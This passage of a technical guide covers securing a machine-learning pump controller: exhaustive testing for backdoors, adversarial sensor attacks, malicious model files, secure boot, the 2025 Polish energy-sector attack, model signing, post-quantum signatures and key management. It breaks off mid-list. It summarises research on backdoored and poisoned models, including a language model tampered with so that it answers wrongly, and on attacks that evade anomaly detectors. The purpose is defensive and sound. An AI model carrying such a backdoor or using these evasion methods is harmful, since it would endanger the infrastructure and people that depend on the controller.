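### Testing every possible input

Unlike an image network, the pump's model may have few enough possible inputs to test them all. If it takes three readings, each stored as an 8-bit integer, there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One controller could run through them in just under four days, and a desktop simulation would be much faster.

The maker can then check every result against a rule, such as "never exceed 10% speed when the tank is over 95% full". This would find any backdoor that breaks the rule, regardless of its trigger or whether it came from the data, the training or the conversion tool. The test would miss a backdoor that causes harm without breaking a rule, so the rules need as much care as the test.

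A fourth reading would increase the time on one controller to more than two and a half years. If the model remembers earlier readings, there are soon too many possible sequences to cover. This is a reason to prefer a model with few inputs and no memory when it performs nearly as well.

### False readings from other sensors

The maker can use the same table of outputs to check how sensitive the model is to slightly false data, by changing each reading by one step and looking for large jumps in speed. A jump means that electrical noise, or an attacker who can alter one sensor slightly, could change the speed disproportionately.

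For larger systems, testers have to search for the most harmful changes. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, attacked detectors that predict each sensor's value partly from related sensors. In one example on SWaT, they left the tank-level sensor alone and slightly changed the readings from a flow meter and a chemical analyser. The detector then missed real anomalies in the tank level and raised false alarms. Across three datasets, the attack reduced F1 by 36% to 50% on average.

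The attacker had to alter messages from a few sensors and know which sensors the detector links together. The attacker also needed the detector itself or a substitute model to choose the sensors and calculate the changes. That is a lot of preparation, but the attack shows that protecting only the most important sensor may not be enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack that needed less access. It weakened detectors of network attacks by shifting when the attacker's own malicious messages arrived, but it worked only on traffic with enough messages.

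*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes one possible defence: altering SWaT's attack recordings and using them to train more robust detectors. The maker should test any defence on the quantised model. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) presents an attack designed for quantised networks that does worse than existing methods on full-precision ones, so tests on the full-precision original could miss it.

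### Unsafe model files

Some model files can take over the computer that opens them, regardless of what the model predicts. Pickle, a common Python format, can run code while it loads, and its documentation warns against opening untrusted files. Newer formats can also be unsafe. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) discusses CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let a file in the supposedly safe Keras format run an attacker's code even with safe mode on. Some scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still missed files exploiting the flaw weeks after its disclosure.

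Their own tool monitors what a model does to the computer while it loads, trains or runs. Loading a model should rarely involve starting another program or opening a network connection, so the tool allows only expected actions. It raised no false alarms and missed no attacks on their test sets, which included 77,974 real models and 31 demonstration attacks. It doesn't check for poisoned predictions, so it can't replace behavioural tests.

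For the pump, this threat is mainly to the maker's own computers, which hold the training data and build the release. The maker should open outside models only on an isolated machine with no access to signing keys. The microcontroller has no Python to attack, but the code that reads its model file can have ordinary memory errors. If a file specifies a layer larger than the space set aside for it, that code may write past the end of the space and corrupt the firmware's data, so the firmware should check every size and offset before using it. Alternatively, the maker can compile the network's structure into the firmware and load only a fixed number of weights, which leaves very little to parse.

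### A bill of materials for the model

When a flaw like the Keras one comes to light, the maker needs to know which releases it affects. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a product's components that answers this question. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to request one from suppliers, along with details of where the AI models come from. They consider the minimum contents for AI to be the same as for other software, and refer to a paper by the G7's cybersecurity group for possible additions. For the pump, a useful list would contain:

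| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Model file | Version, size and SHA-256 hash |
| Origin | In-house training, or the source and hash of the downloaded model |
| Data | Hashes and dates of the training, calibration and held-out sets |
| Tools | Exact versions and hashes of the training software, converter and compiler |
| Conversion | Bit width, step sizes, offsets and rounding rule |
| Target | Chip revision and version of the code that runs the model |
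| Tests | Limits, largest and average errors, and date |

The maker may not want to show customers all of this, but should keep it for as long as the pumps are in service. It should archive the tools as well as the list of their versions, because the list is of limited use if nobody can still obtain the tools. The guidance also recommends that suppliers tell customers if they discover that a model can take inappropriate action, which a conventional notice about software flaws may not cover.

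### When to test again

A model can lose accuracy while its file stays the same, so a hash check won't detect the problem. Engineers call this drift. It happens when the readings differ from those in training, for example because the pump's impeller has worn, a new housing estate uses more water, or a technician has fitted a sensor with a different range.

The maker should therefore repeat the acceptance tests with recent readings from the site, both at set intervals and after any change to the pump, sensors or firmware. It should also keep the old held-out set to check whether a replacement model can still do what its predecessor could, such as handle a storm that happens once in five years. The joint guidance also advises owners to set performance thresholds below which they return to non-AI control.

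The guidance recommends continually refining models with new plant data, but each new batch is another chance for an attacker to poison the model, and a controller that learned on site would soon be running an untested model. For the pump, it is safer to collect the readings, retrain at the maker's premises and treat the result as a new release. The old model then stays in service longer, so the maker has to weigh the harm from drift against the time that proper testing takes.

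## Sign the firmware and the model, and verify both at start-up

Once a model has passed its tests, the maker signs it and the firmware, and the controller checks both every time it starts. But the program that does the checking is also stored on the controller, where an attacker might replace it. Secure boot therefore starts its chain of checks from code that nobody can change.

### From fixed code to the model

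On the pump controller, start-up could run as follows:

1. The processor runs a short program that the chip manufacturer built into read-only memory (ROM). Nothing verifies this code. The design relies on nobody being able to rewrite it, which also means that nobody can fix a bug in it.
2. The ROM code reads a 32-byte hash from one-time-programmable memory, a set of tiny fuses that the factory can blow but nobody can restore. This is the hash of the maker's public key. The key itself, which can be over ten times longer, is stored with the bootloader.
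3. The ROM code hashes that key, compares the result with the fuses, and uses the key to check the bootloader's signature.
4. The bootloader checks the firmware's signature and starts the firmware.
5. The firmware checks the model's signature, and only then lets the model set the pump speed.

For step 4, the maker can use MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers. According to Trusted Firmware-M's *Secure boot*, it is the default second-stage bootloader in that project, which provides security software for Arm chips. MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes a signed file, or image, that starts with a 32-byte header giving the version and size. The program follows, then a list of metadata entries that includes a SHA-256 hash, the hash of the signer's public key and the signature. MCUboot recalculates the file's hash, compares it with the stored one, finds the matching public key and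 verifies the signature. The header and metadata have to fit within the pump's 140 KB of flash for firmware and 100 KB for the model.

MCUboot checks every new image before installing it, but checks the installed image at start-up only if the developer turns that option on. The check can take one to two seconds on a slow processor. Another option saves the first successful result and skips the check at later starts, but an attacker who changes the flash after that first check can run their own code. The pump controller has little reason to take that risk, because if hashing takes 50 clock cycles per byte, hashing all 240 KB of firmware and model takes about 110 ms, plus the time to verify the signatures.

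### When a check fails

If a new image fails its check, MCUboot erases it and keeps the old one. If the installed image fails, MCUboot hangs. Hanging prevents the attacker's code from running but leaves the pump without a controller, and a town may run out of water. The maker therefore has to decide what the plant should do after each kind of failure.

| What fails | What the controller does | What happens to the pump |
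|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | The ROM code stops, because the flash has no room for a second bootloader | The motor drive stops when commands cease; staff can run the pump by hand |
| Firmware | The bootloader tries the older copy, and stops if that fails too | The pump continues with the older firmware, or stops as above |
| Model | The firmware starts the fallback controller and sends an alarm | The pump runs at a fixed speed between a low and a high water mark |

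The signed firmware includes a fallback controller, a simpler, verified controller that takes over from the learned model. It may waste electricity, but it keeps water in the tank. Without it, an attacker could stop the pump by changing a single byte of the model, because the signature check would fail and the controller would not run.

In step 5, the firmware checks the model instead of leaving that to MCUboot. MCUboot can verify several images, but it does so before it starts the first one, so a damaged model might prevent sound firmware from running.

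### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, described the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026. Each farm connects to the grid through a substation, where a remote terminal unit (RTU) lets the distribution company monitor and control the connection. The attackers got in through firewalls that allowed remote login from the internet without a second factor.

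Most of the affected farms used Hitachi's RTU560, which still had a factory account named "Default" with permission to install firmware. The attackers used this account to upload firmware with 240 meaningless bytes inserted where the program starts. The processor reached an invalid instruction and restarted, repeating this indefinitely.

The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution companies could no longer communicate with or remotely control them. CERT Polska concluded that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The security company Dragos reported that owners eventually recovered the RTUs, but some other devices were beyond repair, according to SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities*.

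A working signature check would have rejected the corrupted file. Hitachi had added one, called secure update, in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to turn it on. Of the four versions that CERT Polska found on the farms, only 13.5.2 was recent enough to have the feature, and nobody had enabled it on the devices running that version.

CERT Polska adds that even if secure update had been enabled, attackers could have bypassed it through a known flaw, CVE-2024-2617. But in March 2026, Hitachi Energy narrowed the flaw's description in the US vulnerability database. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-2617*, the bypass works only if the owner has not enabled secure update on all of the RTU's communication units. An RTU with secure update enabled on every unit would probably have rejected the file. CISA's *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series Product*, from January 2025, recommends version 13.6.1 with secure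 update enabled on every unit, but CERT Polska gives 13.7.7 as the version that fixed the flaw. An owner should confirm the right version with Hitachi.

The attack on the farms is relevant to the pump because the pump's model sits in the same flash as its firmware, although the attack involved no learned model. CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote part of a file-destroying script that the attackers used against a manufacturing company the same day, but that script didn't affect the RTUs.

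The maker should ship the pump controller with signature checking on, and no user account should be able to turn it off. If several processors in the device accept firmware, each needs the check.

The controller also has to verify a new file before it overwrites a working one. An RTU that kept only one copy of its firmware and checked the signature only at start-up would have refused to run the corrupted file, but the good copy would already have been gone, and the RTU would have been just as useless.

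The attackers also did damage that no signature check would have prevented. At farms with RTUs from another company, Mikronika, they logged in with default passwords and ran a command to delete all the files. At a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, they switched Siemens PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded the control logic from backups, and customers kept their heat and power. The pump's owner therefore needs a different password for each device, and offline copies of the firmware and model.

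Some older controllers cannot verify firmware. CISA's alert on the attack, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, advises owners to prioritise updates that add this ability. Until owners can install these updates, their incident plans should allow for devices that stop working.

### Blocking old releases that have valid signatures

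A ban on older versions stops an attacker from reinstalling a flawed release that the maker signed. Suppose release 1.1 of the pump's model overfills the tank in storms, and release 1.2 fixes the problem. An attacker who kept a copy of 1.1 can send it to the controller, and its signature is still valid because the maker signed it. The ban would not have stopped the corrupted RTU firmware, which was labelled version 13.5.3, newer than anything on the farms.

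An anti-rollback counter lets a device reject older releases even when their signatures are valid. Each release carries a security counter inside its signed data, and the device stores the highest value it has accepted. It rejects any release with a lower value.

| Model release | Change | Security counter | Accepted by a pump that has run 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | 1 | No |
| 1.1 | Smoother speed changes | 1 | No |
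| 1.2 | No longer overfills in storms | 2 | Yes |
| 1.3 | Retrained for a new housing estate | 2 | Yes |

The counter is separate from the version number, so the owner can return from 1.3 to 1.2 if the new model performs badly. Trusted Firmware's *secure boot rollback protection* requires developers to raise the counter when a release fixes a security flaw. A model's maker should also raise the counter after fixing a dangerous output, even if no attacker caused it.

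The device must keep its stored value where an attacker can't reset it. Trusted Firmware's *Docs* describe an early boot stage that keeps the value in one-time-programmable memory, which limits how often the maker can raise it. If the pump's chip has 64 fuses for this purpose and each increase uses one, the firmware and the model share about three increases a year over a 20-year service life.

Raising the counter also makes the older backup copy unusable, so the controller should raise it only after the new release has run successfully. If a pump installs a release with a counter of 60 instead of 6, it will reject releases with counters from 7 to 59, and nobody can restore the fuses. Semiconductor Engineering's *Learnings From The Polish Energy Sector Attacks* advises designers to look for irreversible states like this one, because the attackers in Poland wanted to disable equipment rather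 than take control of it. The signing tool should reject any release that raises the counter by more than one.

### One signed image or two

Many small devices have the model compiled into the firmware. *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020) explains that TensorFlow Lite Micro, the microcontroller version of Google's toolkit, works this way. One signature then covers both the firmware and the model. The alternative is to sign them separately.

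| | One image | Two images |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a new model | 240 KB, about 205 seconds | 100 KB, about 85 seconds |
| Compatibility | The maker tests and ships a fixed pair | The device has to reject pairs that don't fit |
| Who may sign | Whoever signs the firmware | Different teams or companies, each with its own key |
| Damage to the model | The whole image fails, including the fallback controller | The firmware starts and runs the fallback controller |

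The two extra minutes hardly matter for one pump, but they add up when 50 pumps share a radio channel. Sending the combined image to them one at a time takes almost three hours, compared with just over one hour for the model alone.

The choice of signer matters more. When the firmware and the model come from different companies that update them independently, Vakulenko recommends giving the device a separate key for verifying models. MCUboot recently made this easier in builds for Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The release notes for version 2.5.0 list support for several verification keys in those builds.

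Adding a separate key for the model can make the firmware less secure. According to its documentation, MCUboot searches a list of keys for the one that matches an image. If the model supplier's key is on the same list as the maker's, anyone who steals the supplier's key may also be able to sign firmware that the controller accepts. The maker should test that the controller rejects firmware signed with the model key.

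Separate images for the firmware and the model are the better choice for the pump, mainly because the fallback controller keeps working if the model is damaged. Separate images help much less on a device without a fallback controller, and a single image avoids the work of matching the model to the firmware.

### Binding the model to its firmware and hardware

If the firmware and the model are separate images, both can have valid signatures and still be incompatible. Suppose the firmware passes the model three readings in the order depth, inflow and outflow, and a later firmware version swaps the last two. An old model would run without an error but calculate the wrong speeds.

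The maker can prevent this by adding a few fields to the model's signed data and having the firmware compare them with its own values:

| Field | Value for the pump | The firmware accepts the model if |
|---|---|---|
| Device class | Tank pump controller, board revision C | It matches the class stored in the device |
| Sensor range | 0 to 5 m of water | It matches the installed sensor |
| Interface number | 3, meaning these three readings in this order | It equals the firmware's own number |
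| Lowest firmware version | 2.4 | The installed version is 2.4 or later |
| Security counter | 2 | It is no lower than the stored value |

MCUboot has predefined metadata entries for the vendor, the device class and dependencies between images. These entries belong in the protected area of the image's metadata. An attacker could edit metadata outside that area without invalidating the signature, because the image's hash doesn't cover it.

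A minimum firmware version allows every future version, including the one that swaps the readings, so the interface number also has to match exactly. Developers have to remember to change that number. Matching fields don't prove that anyone has tested the firmware and model together; a new compiler, for example, could change how the firmware rounds. A stricter maker can send the controller a short signed list of the pairs that passed the acceptance tests. Two SHA-256 hashes identify a pair, so each entry takes 64 bytes.

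### Signing the trained model

The maker also has to protect the model before conversion, when it is a folder of files on a server. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from an industry group for open-source security, covers this stage. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. According to the project's description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software verifies a model by first checking the signature on the list, then recalculating every file's hash and comparing it with the signed one.

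Signing the list as a whole stops an attacker from combining one release's weights with another's settings, provided the list includes the settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that changes templates and metadata outside the signed files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when it is used would prevent this, but people who share models openly rarely do so. For the pump, the folder should contain the weights, the sensor conversion constants and the calibration readings.

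The signer can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to store a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process. The signer's computer proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no deletions. The signer gets proof of the entry, so others can verify the model after the certificate expires.

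The log helps a company discover an insider who signs an unapproved model in its name, but only if someone at the company monitors the log. Someone also has to make sure that signatures are checked. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with OMS, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that people still have to verify the signatures by hand when they download models to run on servers.

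### Linking the trained model to the converted file

The pump cannot use an OMS signature on the trained model to check the file it runs, because quantisation produces a different file with a different hash. Signing the 8-bit file as well shows who released it, but not that it came from the approved model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of quantised language models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and know what a mismatch with the published file meant.

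Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections that had published their inputs. They got one exact match using only the published instructions. After they supplied two missing details, seven matched on one type of processor and five on another. The details were the format of each group of weights and a compiler setting that lets a processor calculate a × b + c in one step, rounding once instead of twice. The small difference in rounding can change the chosen step size and therefore the stored integers. Turning the setting off had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested.

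Calibration caused another mismatch. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries exactly matched the originals, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The pump's maker should therefore store the calculated activation ranges along with the readings used to calculate them. The pump's simple rounding should be easier to reproduce than the formats in this study, which search for the best step size, but the maker still has to test it.

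Only an exact match of the hashes rules out tampering through small changes to the model. Liu and Tsai altered a language model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change was small enough to pass for an ordinary difference between computers.

To link the two releases, the maker can sign a record at each stage:

| Signed record | Signer | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
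| OMS signature | Training server | All the files of the trained model |
| Conversion record | Build server | The trained model, calibration data, tools and settings to the hash of the 8-bit file |
| Test report | Test engineer | The hash of the 8-bit file to its results |
| Device signature | Release manager | The 8-bit file and its compatibility fields to the image that the pump installs |

The conversion record can use the format of in-toto, a system for documenting how people and computers produced a piece of software. Each in-toto statement has a subject, a type and details (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). Here the subject is the hash of the 8-bit file, the type is "model conversion", and the details are the hashes of the inputs, the compiler settings and the kind of processor. The second computer, which already repeats the conversion during testing, works from this record. The release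 manager signs the image only if the second computer gets the same hash and the test report also refers to that hash.

These records show that the 8-bit file was converted faithfully from the approved model. But if an attacker trained that model so that rounding activates a backdoor, the second computer will reproduce the backdoor exactly.

### Which checks run where

The OMS tools are written in Python and, when used with Sigstore, have to verify certificates and log entries. They suit a build server, but the pump controller needs a much shorter procedure.

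| Check | Build server | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature and list of file hashes | Before conversion | No |
| Transparency log | Continuously, for unexpected entries | No |
| Repeated conversion | Before release | No |
| Device signature and hash | Before release | Before installation and at every start |
| Compatibility fields | Before release | Before installation and at every start |
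| Security counter | That it rises by no more than one | That it is no lower than the stored value |

The controller cannot verify that anyone carried out the first three checks. It accepts any compatible image with a valid device signature and a high enough counter, so an attacker who can use the release manager's private key can bypass the build server.

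## Choose signature algorithms and keep keys safe for decades

An attacker may steal the maker's private key, or calculate it from the public key if the signature algorithm has a weakness. The maker therefore needs an algorithm that is likely to stay secure for as long as the pumps are in use, a safe place for the keys, and a way to replace the algorithm or the keys if either fails.

### Comparing the algorithms

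Most devices in service check RSA signatures or elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA and Ed25519. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate the private keys for all three from their public keys, but nobody has built one that large. Quantum-resistant algorithms run on ordinary chips but rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. ML-DSA relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions.

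In *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) measured several algorithms on a 64 MHz Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller processor. The table combines their measurements with sizes from Regenscheid (2026), Sie's *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) and *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026). The ML-DSA measurements are for Dilithium, the draft that became ML-DSA. The sending times assume that the pump's link carries 960 bytes per second, because serial links typically add two framing bits to each byte.

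| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Time to send signature | Time to verify | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.07 s | 40 ms | 1.9 KB |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | 0.07 s | 313 ms | 1.0 KB |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | 0.4 s | No figure | No figure |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.5 s | 53 ms | 36 KB |
| LMS, two stacked trees | 60 | 4,756 | 5.0 s | 123 ms | 1.6 KB |
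| XMSS | 68 | 2,500 or more | 2.6 s or more | About three times the hashing of LMS | No figure |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 8.2 s | No figure | No figure |

The software library can affect speed more than the algorithm does. A smaller Ed25519 library took 1,953 ms on the same chip, almost 50 times as long as the one in the table. For SLH-DSA-128s, Sie reports only desktop verification times, which were 28 times those of ML-DSA-44.

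With framing bits, the pump's 100 KB model takes about 107 seconds to send, instead of the 85 seconds calculated without them. An ML-DSA-44 signature adds 2.4% to that time and an SLH-DSA signature adds less than 8%, so signature size is a poor reason to reject a quantum-resistant algorithm for updates. Signature size matters more for short messages. If the pump signed a reading every five seconds with ML-DSA-44, the signatures alone would use half the link's capacity.

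Verification time is manageable too. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) reports 44 ms for ML-DSA-44 and 120 ms for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, on a simpler processor running at 125 MHz. At the pump's 110 MHz, the same processor would need about 137 ms for ML-DSA-87. This delay hardly matters at start-up, but a controller that checks an update while the pump is running has to spread the work over the spare time in two control cycles.

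Memory is a bigger constraint, since ML-DSA-44 would use a seventh of the pump's RAM while running. The verification code also needs flash. Banegas and colleagues estimated that switching to Dilithium made a firmware update of about 50 KB 4.3% larger, or 34% larger if the update also carried the cryptographic code. Installing that code at the factory keeps updates smaller.

Falcon, another lattice algorithm, looks better than ML-DSA on these measures, with 666-byte signatures, 15 ms to verify and under 5 KB of working memory. But NIST is still standardising it, so a maker that adopts it now risks the details changing before the standard is final.

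### Why long-lived devices need the change early

Makers of long-lived devices have reason to replace ECDSA before quantum computers can forge its signatures. A forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts the old algorithm, but a pump controller installed in 2027 with a 20-year life would go on accepting ECDSA signatures until 2047. Encrypted data is exposed even sooner, because an attacker can record it today and decrypt it once quantum computers are good enough.

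The maker can't safely wait for the first quantum attack before sending out a new signature algorithm, because the pumps would check that update with the old algorithm, and an attacker could forge an update that passes the same check. Banegas and colleagues point out that signatures made before a breakthrough remain sound, but an ordinary signature doesn't prove when it was made, so a controller can't tell those earlier signatures from later forgeries.

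If the ROM code that checks the bootloader supports only ECDSA, no update can add another algorithm. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that buyers who neglect this may have to replace the hardware later. A maker that has to use such a chip can permanently write-protect the bootloader so that an attacker can't change it even with a forged signature, but then the maker can't fix bugs in it either.

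The US government has set dates for the move to post-quantum cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's final plan, published in October, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) summarises its timetable. The other dates come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) and a March talk on NSA's requirements (Stern, 2026).

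| Date | Requirement | Applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | US national security systems | Otto |
| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of using them | US national security systems | Stern |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, so continued use carries a risk that the user has to accept | Users of NIST standards | EconoTimes |
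| 31 December 2031 | Digital signatures must be quantum-resistant | High-value and high-impact US federal systems | Coker |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves | Users of NIST standards | EconoTimes |

A town's water utility may not have to meet any of these dates. But its pump controllers could still be running 12 years after NIST disallows their signature algorithm, so the utility has good reason to ask for quantum-resistant verification when it buys them.

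NSA approves ML-DSA-87 for any signature, and LMS and XMSS for firmware and software. ML-DSA-44, the version in most small-device comparisons, would not qualify. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, which is still small compared with the model, and takes 4.8 seconds to send to the pump. SLH-DSA is a NIST standard but is not on NSA's list. A NIST draft from April 2026 proposes more versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of times, as a firmware key does.

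### HAWK and the case for replaceable algorithms

A quantum-resistant algorithm can still fail against ordinary computers. HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a future NIST signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, with occasional guidance from one researcher, then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000.

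The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended strength, and small size was much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it in July 2026. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) presents that decision as a success for the review process. HAWK had not been deployed, so no devices needed updating.

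That is a fair defence of the process, and the attack does not affect ML-DSA. But a maker who had put HAWK in a chip's ROM without waiting for the standard would have had no way to fix it. Confidence in standardised algorithms can fall too. About four months later, according to Otto, Anthropic disclosed research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The company says it is now somewhat less confident in the standard over the long run, although the research is not a practical break.

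The device maker should be able to replace the signature algorithm as well as the key. The device needs spare flash for new verification code and fields large enough for longer keys and signatures. Each stored key should work with only one algorithm, so that an attacker can't choose a weaker one. After a change, the device has to stop accepting the old algorithm, because otherwise the new one adds no protection.

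LMS is a good choice for the pump's ROM code and bootloader, which are difficult or impossible to change, because its security depends only on a hash function. The firmware can use ML-DSA-87 to check the model. If someone breaks ML-DSA, the maker can replace that check with a firmware update signed using LMS. The maker has to confirm that the chip and bootloader support LMS. If they don't, that may be a reason to choose another chip.

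A cautious maker could also require an ECDSA signature alongside the new one, so that an attacker would have to forge both. This adds only 64 bytes to the data sent over the link, but EconoTimes reports that NIST warns such hybrids can add complexity, security risks and cost.

### Why an LMS key must never sign twice

LMS and XMSS use a tree to combine many one-time keys under a single public key. A tree of height 10 has 1,024 (2¹⁰) one-time keys. That is plenty for a pump's releases, but the keys could run out if a build server signs every nightly test version. With the 192-bit hash that NSA recommends and a common setting, one such tree produces 1,500-byte signatures, far smaller than those in the table, which come from a version that stacks two trees. The rules for US national security systems do not allow this stacking.

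To make a one-time key, the signer picks a random secret for each digit that the key will sign, then hashes each secret 15 times. The results determine the public key. To sign a file, the signer writes the file's hash as digits from 0 to 15. If a digit is 9, the signature contains that digit's secret hashed nine times. The verifier hashes this value six more times and checks that the result agrees with the public key.

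An attacker who has the ninth hash can't work backwards to the eighth, but can calculate the tenth and so change the digit from 9 to 10. Extra checksum digits prevent this, because they go down when the other digits go up, and an attacker can't lower a digit.

If the maker signs a second file with the same one-time key, and the digit in that position is 3, an attacker who has both signatures can produce any digit from 3 to 15 there. At every other position, including those in the checksum, the attacker can likewise start from the lower of the two digits. The attacker can then search for a malicious file whose digits are all high enough, and every further reuse of the key makes the search easier.

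Key reuse can happen by accident. Sie lists three causes: a restored backup, a cloned device, and a power failure before the signer saves its counter. For the pump's maker, the most likely case is that the signing server fails after release 42, staff restore a backup from release 40, and the server uses keys 41 and 42 again.

The signer should therefore save the new counter before it releases a signature, and skip some keys after every restart. Losing ten keys out of 1,024 makes little difference. The maker also shouldn't copy the tree to a spare signing machine. It is safer to create a second tree there and install both public keys in the pumps at the factory.

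ML-DSA and SLH-DSA don't have this problem, so they suit makers who sign in several places or can't track the counter reliably. Banegas and colleagues consider the counter easy to manage for software updates, because updates already need version numbers. That is reasonable unless a version needs a second signature, for example after someone corrects its metadata.

### Who holds the keys

The maker should keep its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and signs with them without releasing them. Encryption Consulting says NSA's rules require HSMs and strict tracking of used keys for LMS and XMSS.

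A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key hard to copy, but an attacker who controls the build server can still have the HSM sign a bad model, and the signature will be valid. The HSM should therefore require approval from two people, each using a separate computer to compare the file's hash with the one in the test report. Someone should also regularly compare the HSM's log with the list of releases.

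The firmware and model teams need separate keys, and the firmware key needs stricter protection. Someone who steals the model key can make the pump run at the wrong speed, but the high-level switch still works and the firmware still limits the model. With the firmware key, they can remove those limits and the check on the model's signature. The firmware key can stay offline between releases, while the model team may need its key more often to sign retrained models.

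ML-DSA can also keep the two uses apart with a short context string that the signer includes. As *Zirah* (2026) explains, verification works only with the same string. If the firmware always checks for "pump model", it will reject a signature the maker created for something else.

### Dividing power with The Update Framework and Uptane

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates that remain safe after some keys have been stolen. It gives four roles separate keys:

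| Role | What it signs | Usual place for the key | What a thief can do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, divided among several people | Nothing, if root changes need two signatures |
| Targets | The hash and size of each release file | Offline | Sign a bad release, but not make devices see it as current |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists, so nobody can mix old and new ones | Offline or on a server | Sign a false set of versions, but not make devices see it as current |
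| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with an expiry date a day or so away | On a server | Hide new releases until other signatures expire |

An attacker normally needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to install a malicious file. A company can delegate part of the targets role's authority, for example by letting a supplier sign models but not firmware. Using separate keys doesn't provide this protection if the company keeps them all on one server.

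Uptane adapts TUF for vehicles, which contain many small computers with different software. It uses two repositories. The image repository lists every approved file and relies on offline keys. The director repository specifies which of those files each vehicle should install, so its keys have to be online. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if both repositories list the same hash. Someone who breaks into the director can choose among approved files but can't add a new one.

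Small computers in a vehicle may check only the director's signed instructions and leave the other checks to a larger computer, which is called partial verification. An attacker who controls that larger computer and has the director's key can make the small ones accept a malicious file.

The pump could receive everything needed for full verification. Eight ML-DSA-87 signatures, one for each role in each of the two repositories, take about 39 seconds to send. The main difficulties are the extra code and the lack of a trustworthy clock. If the pump loses the time whenever its power fails, it can't check whether a signature has expired.

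In a simpler arrangement, a computer at the control centre performs full verification and checks expiry dates. The pump then installs a file only if the maker has signed it and the utility has signed a statement of the file's hash and the pump's serial number. An attacker who steals only one of their keys can't install anything. The pump also checks the security counter and compatibility fields, which prevents most harmful combinations of old and new files even without a snapshot. The instructions for these checks can go in the update's signed manifest.

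### Replacing a key after theft

The maker needs to have a way to change keys in place before it discovers a theft. It can use the root key, whose hash is in the pump's fuses, to sign a numbered list of the current firmware and model keys. To rotate a key, the maker issues a new list with a higher number, and the pump then rejects any list with a lower number. Leaving a key off the new list revokes it. Rotating keys every few years limits how long a stolen key is useful and lets staff practice a procedure they may otherwise first attempt during an emergency.

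If someone steals the model key, the maker could proceed as follows:

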